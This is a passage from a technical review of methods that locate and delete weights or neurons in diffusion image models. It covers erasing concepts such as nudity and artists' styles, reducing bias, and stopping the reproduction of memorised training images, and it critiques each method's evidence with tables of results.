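| ConceptPrune | 1.8% | 80.4% | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| CAD | – | – | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| UCE | 2.7% | 80.2% | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| ESD | 12.5% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 51.2% |

In the second test, more than a quarter of the images for golf balls, parachutes and petrol pumps still showed the object after ConceptPrune had supposedly erased it. Nguyen and colleagues were testing a competing method, and they used a slightly different model. They also had to choose how many of the early steps must select a weight before it is deleted, a setting the ConceptPrune paper doesn't describe. A plain union has no such setting, so the two groups may not have deleted the same weights. But some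 of the original figures look too good. After erasing one class, Chavhan and colleagues report 98.6% accuracy on the others, while the unmodified model in the later test never exceeded 87%.

The nudity results agree better. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, ConceptPrune reduced the number that led to nudity from 796 to 47, a fall of 94.1%. Nguyen and colleagues counted exposed body parts instead and found that the number fell from 798 to 62.

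One limitation of ConceptPrune is its choice of reference prompts. After deleting the weights for the English springer, a breed of dog, the researchers noticed that some related breeds had disappeared too. They had compared target prompts such as "an English springer in a garden" with reference prompts such as "a garden". This comparison would also select weights that the model uses for any dog, or for any object in a garden. Reference prompts about other dogs would separate the breed from dogs in general. Similarly, using "a cat" as the reference for Van Gogh's style would also select weights used for painting in general, and testing on photographs of everyday scenes can't show whether Monet's style was damaged too.

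### Estimating what each weight contributes

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a score tied directly to the effect of deletion. They define a number $J(c, w)$ that measures how strongly a model with weights $w$ expresses a concept $c$, and assume that each weight contributes a fixed amount to it:

$$J(c, \tilde w) \approx b_c + \sum_i \alpha_{c,i}\, m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if weight $i$ is present and 0 if it is deleted, $b_c$ is a constant, and $\alpha_{c,i}$ is the contribution of weight $i$ to the concept.

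The contributions could be found by experiment: delete random groups of weights many times, measure $J$ each time, and fit the equation to the results. Earlier researchers needed 100,000 such trials to explain a single prediction of an image classifier. Diffusion models are much slower to run, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the contributions from the gradient:

$$\alpha_{c,i} \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

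This score is the same product of weight and gradient as in Cones, and it relies on the same linear approximation. A single backward pass gives the score for every weight.

To erase a concept, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the noise the model predicts with the concept's prompt and with an empty prompt:

$$J = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_c)\rVert_2^2$$

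This is the squared length of the difference that guidance amplifies, and Wen and colleagues used the size of that difference to detect memorised prompts. If it falls to zero, the word "parachute" no longer affects the image. CAD deletes the weights with the highest positive contributions, about 0.1% for an object and 0.075% for nudity, and limits how many it deletes from each row.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the approximation by deleting a small random group of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the actual ones. However, deleting all the weights in CAD's list at once is a harsher test of a straight-line estimate, because they are the most influential ones. Another experiment suggests that the estimate fails for large changes. They multiplied the weights with negative contributions by a constant, which should also weaken the concept. A factor of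 1.5 left accuracy on the target class unchanged at about 78%, while a factor of 2 reduced it to 3.5%. If the effect on $J$ were proportional to the change in each weight, a factor of 1.5 should have had half as much effect on $J$ as a factor of 2.

CAD erased objects more reliably than ConceptPrune and did less damage to the other classes, though UCE did even less. When CAD was used to remove nudity, the number of exposed body parts fell from 798 to 43. FID on ordinary captions improved from 14.13 to 12.44, which fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that deleting the right weights can improve images in general. In newer models, deleting at most 0.03% of the weights reduced the number of exposed body parts by 87% in SDXL and by 69% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

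Nguyen and colleagues also compared different parts of the U-Net, deleting the highest-scoring weights in one kind of layer at a time.

| Layers with deleted weights | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

The feed-forward figures match the main results, so CAD's success with objects comes from feed-forward layers alone. Deleting cross-attention weights erased the object less often and harmed other objects much more. Cross-attention still matters, since LocoGen removed styles by changing the prompt in only two cross-attention layers. Each cross-attention weight probably affects many words at once, so it's hard to remove one concept by deleting weights without disturbing others.

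### Weights that lower a concept

Some weights have negative contributions, so deleting them should strengthen the concept. To find such weights, Nguyen and colleagues redefined $J$ as the negative of the model's denoising error on five real photographs of the object. They then deleted the weights with the most negative contributions.

| Object | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
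| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| Petrol pump | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% |

Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.4 to 4 percentage points. Deleting the negative weights for nudity raised the count of exposed body parts from 798 to 991.

The negative weights that Nguyen and colleagues present as a discovery closely resemble the concept neurons in Cones. Since $J$ is now the error with its sign reversed, a negative contribution to $J$ means that the product of the weight and the error's gradient is positive, which is the criterion in Cones. The main differences are that Cones adds a term to protect other images and starts from a subject the model has never seen. So the term "concept neuron" is used for weights with opposite effects. Deleting them makes the cat appear in Cones but makes Van Gogh's style disappear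 in ConceptPrune.

The earlier doubt about Cones also applies here. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the negative weights as suppressing knowledge in the original model, but they chose which weights to delete by lowering the error on five photographs, so the deletion may have tuned the model rather than released suppressed knowledge. They also picked those photographs using the same classifier that later graded the images. Deleting the weights clearly changes how often the classifier recognises a church, but it is less certain that the weights normally keep the model from generating churches.

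### Does deletion remove the concept?

If a small set of weights contained all of the model's information about churches, deleting those weights should prevent any prompt from producing a church. Both research teams tested this with UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that adjusts a prompt's wording until the edited model draws what the edit was meant to remove.

| Target | ConceptPrune, original test | ConceptPrune, repeated test | CAD |
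|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 22.2% | 76% | 48% |
| Parachute | 34.0% | 92% | 56% |
| Tench | 10.4% | 34% | 22% |
| Nudity | 64.8% | 78% | 68% |

Nguyen and colleagues take CAD's comparatively low rates as further support for their hypothesis that knowledge is localised in a few weights. The rates better support a weaker conclusion, that the deleted weights appear to be necessary for the usual route from the word to the picture but not for every route. A reworded prompt still succeeds in about half of all attempts, so the remaining weights must contain most of what the model needs to draw a church.

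Deletion also affects neighbouring concepts. Nguyen and colleagues erased the styles of five artists and measured the change with LPIPS, a score for the visible difference between two images. Erasing Rembrandt's style changed images in that style by 0.320 and images in other artists' styles by 0.152. The researchers noticed that erasing it could also affect Caravaggio's similar style, and suggest that some weights serve several concepts. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) makes the same criticism of ConceptPrune and similar methods, arguing that one neuron may respond to several concepts, so deleting it can't remove only one of them. It proposes searching for features with a sparse autoencoder instead.

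Another objection applies to scores based on size. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats each neuron's weights in the key and value matrices as a vector, with a length and a direction. Rotating a layer's vectors together by a small angle clearly changed what the model drew for "cat", but changing only their lengths did not. The Wanda score uses absolute values, so it ignores the signs of the weights, which are part of the direction. However, the experiment used cross-attention rather than feed-forward layers, and deleting individual weights also changes a vector's direction. The experiment weakens the case for ranking weights by size more than it weakens the results of deleting them.

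### Concept graphs

If concepts share weights, it would be useful to know which ones share most. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, tried to measure this in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generate an image $I_c$ for a concept $c$, compute the CLIP score between image and prompt, and take the gradient of that score with respect to the key, query and value weights. For each attention head $h$, they average the absolute values:

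$$G_h(c) = \text{mean}\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{CLIP}(I_c, c)}{\partial W_h}\right|$$

A head counts only if its value exceeds the average over all heads by two standard deviations. The others are set to zero. The result is a list of numbers $g(c)$, which they call the concept's fingerprint. The shared strength of two concepts is the cosine similarity of their fingerprints, averaged over keys, queries and values:

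$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r\in\{k,q,v\}}\cos\big(g_r(c_i),\,g_r(c_j)\big)$$

Suppose only three heads matter and the fingerprints of two concepts are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). They share only the first head, so their cosine is $9/25 = 0.36$. Identical fingerprints give 1, and fingerprints with no common heads give 0. In a concept graph, each concept is a node, and the shared strength of two concepts is the weight of the line between their nodes.

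Mansi and colleagues speak of concept neurons, but the graph compares whole heads, so two concepts could depend on entirely different weights within the same heads and still get a shared strength of 1. The comparison also relies on very few heads. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 128 cross-attention heads, 8 in each of 16 layers. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two standard deviations above the average, and if the values followed a bell curve, only about three heads would remain.

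The score also differs from CAD's in that it doesn't multiply the gradient by the weight. It measures how sensitive the CLIP score is to a small change in each weight, so a weight that is already almost zero can score highly even though deleting it would change almost nothing. Taking the absolute value removes the distinction between weights that raise a concept and weights that lower it. Since there is no contrast set, heads that matter for every picture can appear in every fingerprint.

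Mansi and colleagues used the graph to reduce bias. For example, the text encoder placed "nurse" closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". They trained the text encoder and then the cross-attention weights until "nurse" was equally close to both. They measured bias as how far the proportions of generated people were from an equal split, averaged over four occupations. For gender, this deviation fell from 0.564 to 0.032. In a single occupation, that would be a change from about a 90/10 split to about 52/48. The deviation fell from 0.558 to 0.043 for race and from 0.752 to 0.054 for age, though two other methods did slightly better on age.

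This is a strong result for reducing bias, but the evidence about neurons is only correlational. Mansi and colleagues did not switch off the shared heads, so it is unknown whether the model needs them for either concept. Their training changed the text encoder and cross-attention weights throughout the U-Net. The more balanced images show that the training worked, but not that the shared heads caused the original bias.

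The gradient score comes from an earlier method called TRuST, which applies it to single weights. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) used it to choose which weights to retrain to remove a concept. Retraining only those weights reduced the share of benchmark prompts that produced nudity from 17.9% to 0.11%, so changing them is enough to suppress the concept. But the researchers had to recompute the list of weights after every training step, because a list of the weights the concept is sensitive to in the original model becomes outdated as soon as the first few weights change.

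## How are neurons tied to one memorised image found?

A memorised image usually has only one known caption, so researchers can't average over many prompts as they can when looking for Van Gogh's style. Hintersdorf and colleagues designed NeMo ("neuron memorization") to work from that one caption. It switches off the neurons that respond most unusually to the caption, until the model no longer moves towards the same image from every seed. Then it switches neurons back on, leaving off only those that would make the model copy the image again.

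In its second stage, NeMo tests every neuron that it reports. ConceptPrune and CAD have no such stage. They delete a whole list of weights and check the result, so some of those weights could be irrelevant.

### Measuring copying after one step

The search has to test many combinations of neurons, which would take far too long if each test needed finished images. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore run only the first denoising step, after which, as Webster had noticed, a memorised caption already yields a recognisable copy. They subtract the starting noise from the denoiser's first prediction:

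$$\delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_T, T, y) - x_T$$

The input at this step is almost pure noise, so a perfect noise prediction would nearly equal it, and $\delta$ is the difference between the denoiser's prediction and the input. For a memorised prompt, $\delta$ already resembles the final image in outline, whatever the seed. For an ordinary prompt, $\delta$ has no clear structure and varies from seed to seed.

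To compare the differences $a$ and $b$ from two seeds, they rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and compute the structural similarity, SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images are:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the values, $\sigma^2$ their variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ their covariance, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical inputs score 1. Ten seeds give 45 pairs, and the memorisation score is the highest SSIM among them.

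This score averaged 0.358 for 50,000 ordinary LAION captions, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The search counts a prompt as no longer memorised once its score falls below 0.428, one standard deviation above that average.

The score separates memorised prompts from ordinary ones well. The AUC was 0.98 for all 500 memorised prompts and 0.996 for the verbatim ones, compared with the 0.960 that Wen and colleagues got from a single seed. But 0.428 is a low threshold for calling a prompt memorised. If the scores of ordinary prompts were normally distributed, about one in six would exceed it.

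Hintersdorf and colleagues also describe the score in two ways. In the main text they compare seeds with each other, while in the pseudocode for the search they compare the edited model's differences with the original model's. The two versions could give different results if switching off neurons made every seed lead to the same new image, because the outputs would still resemble each other but not the original output. This probably matters little for verbatim prompts, because the finished images did become varied.

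### The search

NeMo searches seven of the 16 cross-attention value layers: the six in the down blocks and the one in the middle block. Two of these layers have 320 neurons each, two have 640 and three have 1,280, which makes 5,760 in total.

A neuron in a value layer produces one number per token. NeMo takes the average absolute value of these numbers, $a_i(y)$, as the neuron's activation for the prompt $y$, and compares it with the neuron's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary prompts:

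$$z_i(y) = \frac{a_i(y) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 0.4 on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an activation of 1.0 on the memorised prompt. Its z-score is $(1.0 - 0.4)/0.1 = 6$. The full search then runs as follows:

1. Switch off every neuron with a z-score above 5 and compute the memorisation score.
2. If the score is still above 0.428, lower the z-score threshold by 0.25, add the most active neuron in each layer, and compute the score again.
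3. Repeat step 2, adding one more of the most active neurons per layer each time, until the score falls below 0.428.
4. Go through the layers in turn. Switch one layer's candidates back on while the others stay off, and drop them from the list if the score remains below 0.428.
5. Do the same with each remaining neuron individually.

The neuron in the example is a candidate from the first round. A neuron with the same mean and standard deviation but an activation of 0.88 has a z-score of 4.8, so it becomes a candidate in the second round, when the threshold is 4.75. By the ninth round the threshold has fallen to 3, and up to 56 neurons have been added only because they were the most active in their layers.

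Those additions catch neurons that vary a lot on ordinary prompts. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5, the neuron would need an activation of 2.9 to reach a z-score of 5, and a search using only z-scores could miss it even if it mattered for the copy.

For some prompts, the memorisation score never falls below 0.428. The search then stops when the z-score threshold reaches a fixed minimum, and steps 4 and 5 use the memorisation score reached by then as their threshold. The final list of neurons for these prompts can be long, even though switching them all off doesn't stop the copying.

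NeMo needs no gradients. Its search takes about 15 seconds for a verbatim prompt and 45 for a template prompt, and most of that time goes to the last two steps. The search must be run from scratch for each prompt, with several seeds every time, which Lian and colleagues consider a drawback.

### What the final list means

Each neuron on the final list passed a causal test, since switching it back on raised the score above the threshold, but the list may be incomplete. Suppose the model needs both neuron A and neuron B to copy an image, so that switching off either one prevents the copy. If the search switches A back on first, the copying doesn't return because B is still off, so the search drops A from the list and leaves it on. Switching B back on then restores the copying, so B stays on the list. The list now contains only B, although the copy depends on both neurons. Testing B first would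 have left only A.

Suppose instead that either A or B alone is enough to trigger the copy. Both must be switched off to prevent it, so both stay on the list. The length of a list therefore depends on how neurons combine as well as on how many take part. If a list has only one neuron, the copy can't happen without it, at least from that caption, but other neurons may be just as necessary.

### Does the copying stop?

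Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with new seeds, which the search had not used. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons in the same layers. They also compared NeMo with methods that change the prompt or the attention weights and leave the neurons alone. These are the typical results for verbatim prompts:

| Change | SSCD score with the training image | SSCD score between seeds | CLIP score |
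|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| NeMo's neurons off | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Four random tokens added to the prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Attention rescaled (Ren and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Text embedding adjusted (Wen and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The images stopped matching the training image, became varied, and still fitted their prompts. The random control shows that not just any small disturbance of these layers would have done the same. However, slightly disturbing the prompt with four random tokens works as well as disturbing NeMo's neurons. Copying from a caption seems to depend on a fairly exact signal from the text, which can be disrupted in several places.

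Hintersdorf and colleagues couldn't use similarity to the training image to measure the effect on template prompts, because that score was already 0.04 before they switched off any neurons. Instead, they compared the images each prompt produced before and after. This score fell from 1 to 0.05 when they switched off the identified neurons, but stayed at 0.997 when they switched off random ones. The pictures therefore changed almost completely, although this doesn't establish whether every copied part disappeared.

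A later run of NeMo gave weaker results. Kowalczuk and colleagues, whose team included Hintersdorf and Struppek, used the same default settings and the same 500 prompts. The SSCD score for verbatim prompts fell from 0.90 to only 0.33, and 20% of the 112 images still appeared as a copy in at least one of ten attempts. For template prompts, the similarity between images generated before and after switching off the neurons was 0.54, compared with 0.05 in the original paper. Differences in how the two papers summarise ten images per prompt may explain some of the gap, but it is more cautious to expect NeMo to fail for one verbatim image in five than to rely on the original figures.

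Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, looked for partial copies by separating the foreground of each generated image from its background and comparing both with the training images of the memorised prompts. They tested NeMo alongside weight pruning and retraining. Most of the methods removed over 90% of the verbatim copies, and copied backgrounds largely disappeared too, but copied foregrounds persisted. Copied foregrounds are more worrying than copied backgrounds because they are more likely to contain a recognisable product or artwork.

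### How many neurons?

The search found a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. Without its last two steps, the medians were 26.5 and 674.5. Most candidates therefore respond unusually to the caption but are not needed to produce the copy, so a large z-score alone is poor evidence that a neuron matters.

The list had a single neuron for 28 verbatim prompts, which is a quarter of the group if it had 112 members, as in the later study. Two thirds of verbatim prompts and about 30% of template prompts needed five neurons or fewer, but around a third of template prompts had lists of 50 or more. The longest examples are nearly all for shop photographs, including 156 neurons for a navy blue rug, 232 for a laptop backpack and 379 for an iPhone case with a mermaid on it. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that switching off even a large number of neurons doesn't stop the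 copying for such prompts. In the test by Di and colleagues, the lists ranged from 0 to 436 neurons, so the search found nothing to switch off for some memorised prompts.

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that template copies involve more neurons because the images vary more. The search settings may matter just as much. The next table gives the median list lengths under other settings and the effect of switching the neurons off.

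| Setting | Neurons, verbatim | Neurons, template | SSCD score with the training image, verbatim | SSCD score before and after, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (threshold 0.428) | 4 | 21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Threshold 0.288 | 10.5 | 32 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Threshold 0.358 | 6 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Threshold 0.498 | 3 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Guidance on during the search | 3 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
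| Most active neurons not added | 11 | 30 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Steps 4 and 5 left out | 26.5 | 674.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Under most settings, a handful of neurons is enough for a verbatim copy, but the number for a template copy depends much more on the settings. Raising the threshold from 0.428 to 0.498 cuts the median number of neurons for template copies from 21 to 7, and the images still change nearly as much. Searching with classifier-free guidance, which the model also uses to generate the finished images, gives a median of 6. The default numbers therefore don't show that the model spreads a template copy over five times as many neurons as a verbatim one.

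The neurons for verbatim prompts were mostly in the earliest value layers, and those for template prompts extended somewhat deeper. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the search selected neurons in only four of the seven layers for verbatim prompts. The order of the tests strengthens the evidence for the first layer's role. Step 4 tests that layer while the candidates in all the other layers are still off, when its neurons are most likely to seem unnecessary, yet many of them stay on the list.

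### Do the neurons matter for other images?

If these neurons served only to reproduce one memorised image, switching them off should have little effect on other images. Hintersdorf and colleagues counted how many prompts' lists each neuron appeared on, switched off up to 750 of the most frequent, and generated images for COCO captions. FID varied by no more than about 1.5 points. Switching off random neurons that were on none of the lists gave similar results. Since 750 neurons are 13% of those in the seven layers, the model can evidently generate everyday scenes without a sizeable share of them.

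Kowalczuk and colleagues later switched off the neurons from all the verbatim lists together, and FID rose slightly, from 14.44 to 15.16. With all the neurons from the template lists off, it rose to 18.97. KID, a related quality measure, improved at the same time, so it is unclear how much worse the pictures were. In the test by Di and colleagues, an automatic quality rating of the images for the memorised prompts themselves also fell, from 4.02 to 3.63. Some loss is to be expected there, because an image copied from a professional photograph has the same quality as the original.

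Hintersdorf and colleagues also ran 500 ordinary prompts with up to 150 memorisation neurons switched off and compared the outputs of the cross-attention layers with the normal ones. The cosine similarity never fell below 0.98, and they conclude that other neurons can take over for ordinary prompts. The test is weak, because the similarity was also about 0.99 with 150 random neurons off, so the measure barely responds to switching neurons off. With ten neurons off, the first layer's similarity was 0.98 for memorisation neurons and 1.0 for random ones, a small difference which suggests that memorisation neurons may contribute slightly more to ordinary images than an average neuron does.

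Hintersdorf and colleagues also ran the whole search on 500 captions that the model hasn't memorised. It found no neurons for 442 of them, which they take as support for their assumptions about memorisation neurons. But this result follows largely from how the search works. Steps 4 and 5 drop a neuron if the score stays below 0.428 when that neuron is turned back on. An ordinary prompt usually scores below 0.428 even with every neuron on, so these steps drop them all. The other 58 captions are 12% of the total, not far from the one in six that would exceed a threshold of one standard deviation if the scores followed a bell curve.

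The median list for those 58 prompts had 62 neurons, three times the figure for template prompts and 15 times that for verbatim ones. Perhaps a few were memorised without anyone knowing. More likely, some captions produce similar compositions from every seed for reasons other than memorisation, such as a product that always appears in the centre of a white background, and the search lists the neurons that produce the composition. A list of neurons is therefore not in itself evidence of memorisation.

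None of these tests used ordinary prompts about the same subject as the memorised one. The contrast set consists of 50,000 captions on all kinds of subjects, so a neuron that responds to podcasts in general would stand out as much as one that responds only to a particular podcast's cover. Steps 4 and 5 don't separate the two kinds of neuron either, because switching off either one might stop the copy. Some neurons appeared on the lists of several related prompts, including neuron 25 in the first layer, which is associated with pictures of people. Finding out whether a neuron is tied to the memorised image or to its subject would require switching it off and prompting the model for podcast covers it hasn't memorised.

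### Where the search didn't look

Hintersdorf and colleagues chose the seven layers after an experiment with 100 memorised prompts, in which they zeroed the output of one whole key or value layer at a time. Among the value layers, zeroing the first in the down blocks or the one in the middle block affected copying most, while zeroing any of the nine in the up blocks hardly affected it.

Most of the remaining down-block layers also had little effect on their own. The researchers searched them anyway because they expected layers to have combined effects that testing single layers would miss. The same argument applies to the up blocks, which they did not search.

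The search left out key neurons, although key layers did affect copying, two of them strongly. One reason was that without these layers the images often no longer fitted the prompt. The other was that single key neurons are hard to test. The softmax turns all of a layer's keys into attention weights together, so setting one key neuron to zero may change little even if the layer as a whole is essential.

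For the convolutional layers, which process neighbouring image positions together, the researchers switched off a random half of the neurons in one down-block layer at a time. The model still reproduced the training images, although their quality fell and some images collapsed. If copying required five particular neurons in one of these layers, switching off a random half would spare all five only about once in 32 tries. The result is therefore evidence against a small essential group in any one layer, but it is what one would expect if the layers stored the image redundantly.

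They report the same for the feed-forward layers, where switching off many neurons did not stop the copies. But Chavhan and colleagues stopped verbatim copies by deleting feed-forward weights chosen by Wanda score, and Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this. Failing to stop a copy by switching off neurons in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no role, since removing different neurons or weights can succeed.

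### Triggering a copy and storing it

*Finding NeMo* says in its abstract that single neurons are often "responsible for memorizing particular training samples". Later in the paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues claim more narrowly that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out.

The architecture supports the narrower claim. A value layer receives only the text embedding, so for a given prompt its neurons produce the same output for every seed and at every denoising step. The embedding has 77 token positions, so one neuron outputs 77 numbers, while the latent of the finished image has 16,384. Seventy-seven numbers are enough to indicate which picture to produce but too few to describe a detailed photograph, so most of the information about it must come from elsewhere in the network.

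An experiment with weaker interventions is also consistent with this. Hintersdorf and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the neurons on the verbatim lists by a constant instead of setting them to zero.

| Outputs multiplied by | SSCD score with the training image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.08 |

Most of the fall happens as the neurons' output is reduced from half to a quarter of its normal level. At three quarters, the copies are almost intact. If the neurons supplied the picture's content, one might expect it to fade in proportion to their output, whereas a trigger would keep working until the signal became too weak. The figures are medians over many prompts, so they don't show how abruptly any one copy disappears.

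Inputs other than the original caption can also trigger a memorised image. Kowalczuk and colleagues later replaced the captions with optimised embeddings, and the model reproduced the same images even though the neurons NeMo had identified were still switched off.

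## Do different memorised images rely on the same weights or attention heads?

NeMo searches for each prompt's neurons separately, but it finds some of the same neurons for several prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that neurons 25 and 221 in the first value layer together account for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Neuron 25 is associated with people, and neuron 221 appears for several podcast covers. Neurons 507 and 517 in the third value layer appear for several template prompts about iPhone cases. These neurons may respond to the subject rather than to any memorised image.

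Two other groups report broader sharing, one in feed-forward weights and the other in attention heads. If all memorised images relied on the same small part of the model, a developer could stop the copying with one edit instead of searching prompt by prompt.

### A common set of feed-forward weights

In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted* (2024), Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues looked for weights that many memorised prompts have in common. Their method is nearly the same as ConceptPrune, which three of them also developed. They drew ten subsets from the 500 memorised prompts, each with 10 to 50 prompts. For each subset, they computed the Wanda scores of the weights in the second matrix of each of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16 feed-forward layers. They selected a weight if its score was in the top 1% of its row and higher than its score for an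 empty prompt.

Each list contained less than 1% of the weights, and lists from different subsets were very similar. Similarity here is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists, each containing 1% of the weights, would score only about 0.005, so chance can't explain the similarity.

However, two subsets can give similar lists of weights even if the lists for individual images differ. The score combines all the prompts in a subset, which favours weights that matter a little for every prompt over weights that matter a lot for one. Two large samples from the same set of prompts will therefore tend to give similar lists. The set also contains many captions for nearly identical pictures, so two subsets of 50 will usually have some pictures in common.

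Kowalczuk and colleagues avoided the pooling by making a separate list of weights for each input. The overlap between the lists for 100 different memorised prompts was below about 0.6 in most layers, where 0.6 means that two lists of equal length share three quarters of their weights. But the overlap was no higher between different inputs that trigger the same image, so the image being copied seems to have little effect on which weights score highly.

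### The missing comparison with ordinary prompts

The Wanda score would produce some overlap even without memorisation, because it depends partly on the weight's own size, which is the same for every prompt. A weight of 0.8 outranks a weight of 0.1 in the same row unless the smaller weight's input is more than eight times as strong. The largest weights in a row will therefore often be in the top 1%, whatever the prompt.

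The comparison with an empty prompt does little to correct this. A weight passes if its input is stronger with the memorised caption than with no text, so a weight whose input responds to any description of a picture would pass as easily as one whose input responds only to memorised captions.

A comparison with ordinary captions would separate the two explanations. Chavhan and colleagues' abstract describes a contrast between memorised and non-memorised prompts, but the only non-memorised prompt in their comparison is the empty one. The closest available figure comes from Liao and colleagues, who found that roughly 53% of selected cross-attention weights were the same across unrelated ordinary prompts. They looked at different layers and measured overlap differently, so their figure can't simply be subtracted from the overlap between memorised prompts. Still, it makes it likely that a good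 part of that overlap has nothing to do with memorisation.

### Deleting the common weights

Deleting weights is a better test of whether memorised images share them than measuring how much the lists of weights overlap. Chavhan and colleagues made ten pruned models, each by deleting the weights listed for one subset of memorised prompts, and tested each model on the memorised prompts outside its subset. All ten copied training images less than the unmodified model did, and about as little as it did with Wen and colleagues' adjustment of the text embedding.

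Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the deletion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the typical SSCD score for verbatim prompts was 0.90 before any change.

| Prompts used to choose the weights | SSCD score, verbatim | Verbatim images still copied |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own prompt | 0.11 | 0% |
| 10 random memorised prompts | 0.22 | 1% |
| All 500 memorised prompts | 0.20 | 0% |

Since 112 of the 500 prompts produce verbatim copies, ten random prompts would include about two of them. The deletion therefore stopped the copying of roughly 110 images whose captions were not used to choose the weights. This is the strongest evidence that different memorised images depend on common weights. Choosing the weights from an image's own prompt reduced the score further, so some of the relevant weights probably vary from image to image.

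It is less clear that these weights are specific to memorisation. One per cent of the matrices is several hundred thousand weights, more than a hundred times the number that feed four value-layer neurons. Four random tokens in the prompt can be enough to prevent copying, so deleting that many weights that respond strongly to text might stop most copies even if the weights were chosen using ordinary captions. Chavhan and colleagues compared their pruned models with the unmodified model and with Wen and colleagues' method, but not with a model that had lost an equally large set of weights chosen using ordinary captions.

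The effect on other images also suggests that the weights have wider uses. Chavhan and colleagues found no damage, as FID on COCO captions went from 14.49 to 14.35, but in the later test by Kowalczuk and colleagues it worsened from 14.44 to at least 16.86. Kowalczuk and colleagues also ranked five versions of the model with PickScore, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. The version with deleted feed-forward weights had the worst average rank, 3.49, compared with 2.97 for NeMo's version and 2.61 for the unmodified model.

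As further evidence for a common location, Chavhan and colleagues note that their pruned models generate similar images from the same prompt and seed. But these models share nearly all their weights and start from the same noise, so similar images are to be expected even if the deleted weights differ.

### New copies and a newer model

Chavhan and colleagues also tested images that the model had not originally memorised. They took Imagenette, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, duplicated 100 of the photographs 50 times each, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the result. They then ran Carlini and colleagues' 2023 extraction attack, which generates many pictures per prompt (50 in this test) and searches for groups of at least three that closely match, because a model that keeps producing the same picture is probably reproducing a training image.

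The attack flagged nine of the 100 duplicated images, and eight of them were real copies. After pruning, it flagged none. The test is small, with only eight copies, but it suggests that the method works for new copies. It is not evidence that the new copies depend on the same weights as the old ones, because the researchers ran their search again on the retrained model. Pruning the weights found with the original 500 prompts would have tested that.

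They found similar overlaps in Stable Diffusion 2.0, and pruning lowered its SSCD scores. However, all the scores they plot for that model are around 0.1 or lower, even before pruning. By this measure the model was hardly copying to begin with, so the drop is weak evidence of where its copies come from.

### A few attention heads

Lian and colleagues searched cross-attention, using whole heads as their units. Because of classifier-free guidance, each head has two attention maps, one with the prompt and one with an empty string. The semantic-control score of head $h$ in layer $l$ measures how much they differ:

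$$S_{l,h} = 1 - \cos\big(A^{c}_{l,h},\,A^{u}_{l,h}\big)$$

Here $A^c$ is the map with the prompt and $A^u$ the map without it, each written out as one long vector. Suppose there is one image position and three tokens, and the attention weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) without the prompt. If the weights stay the same with the prompt, the score is 0. If they change to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the cosine is $0.17/0.66 \approx 0.26$ and the score is 0.74.

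This score also uses the empty prompt as its reference, but Lian and colleagues compared the scores for memorised and ordinary prompts, a comparison missing from the feed-forward study. In the first four cross-attention layers (0 to 3), more heads had unusually high scores for memorised prompts than for ordinary ones. In deeper layers, the scores for the two kinds of prompt looked similar. For a given image, the same heads had unusually high scores at almost every denoising step.

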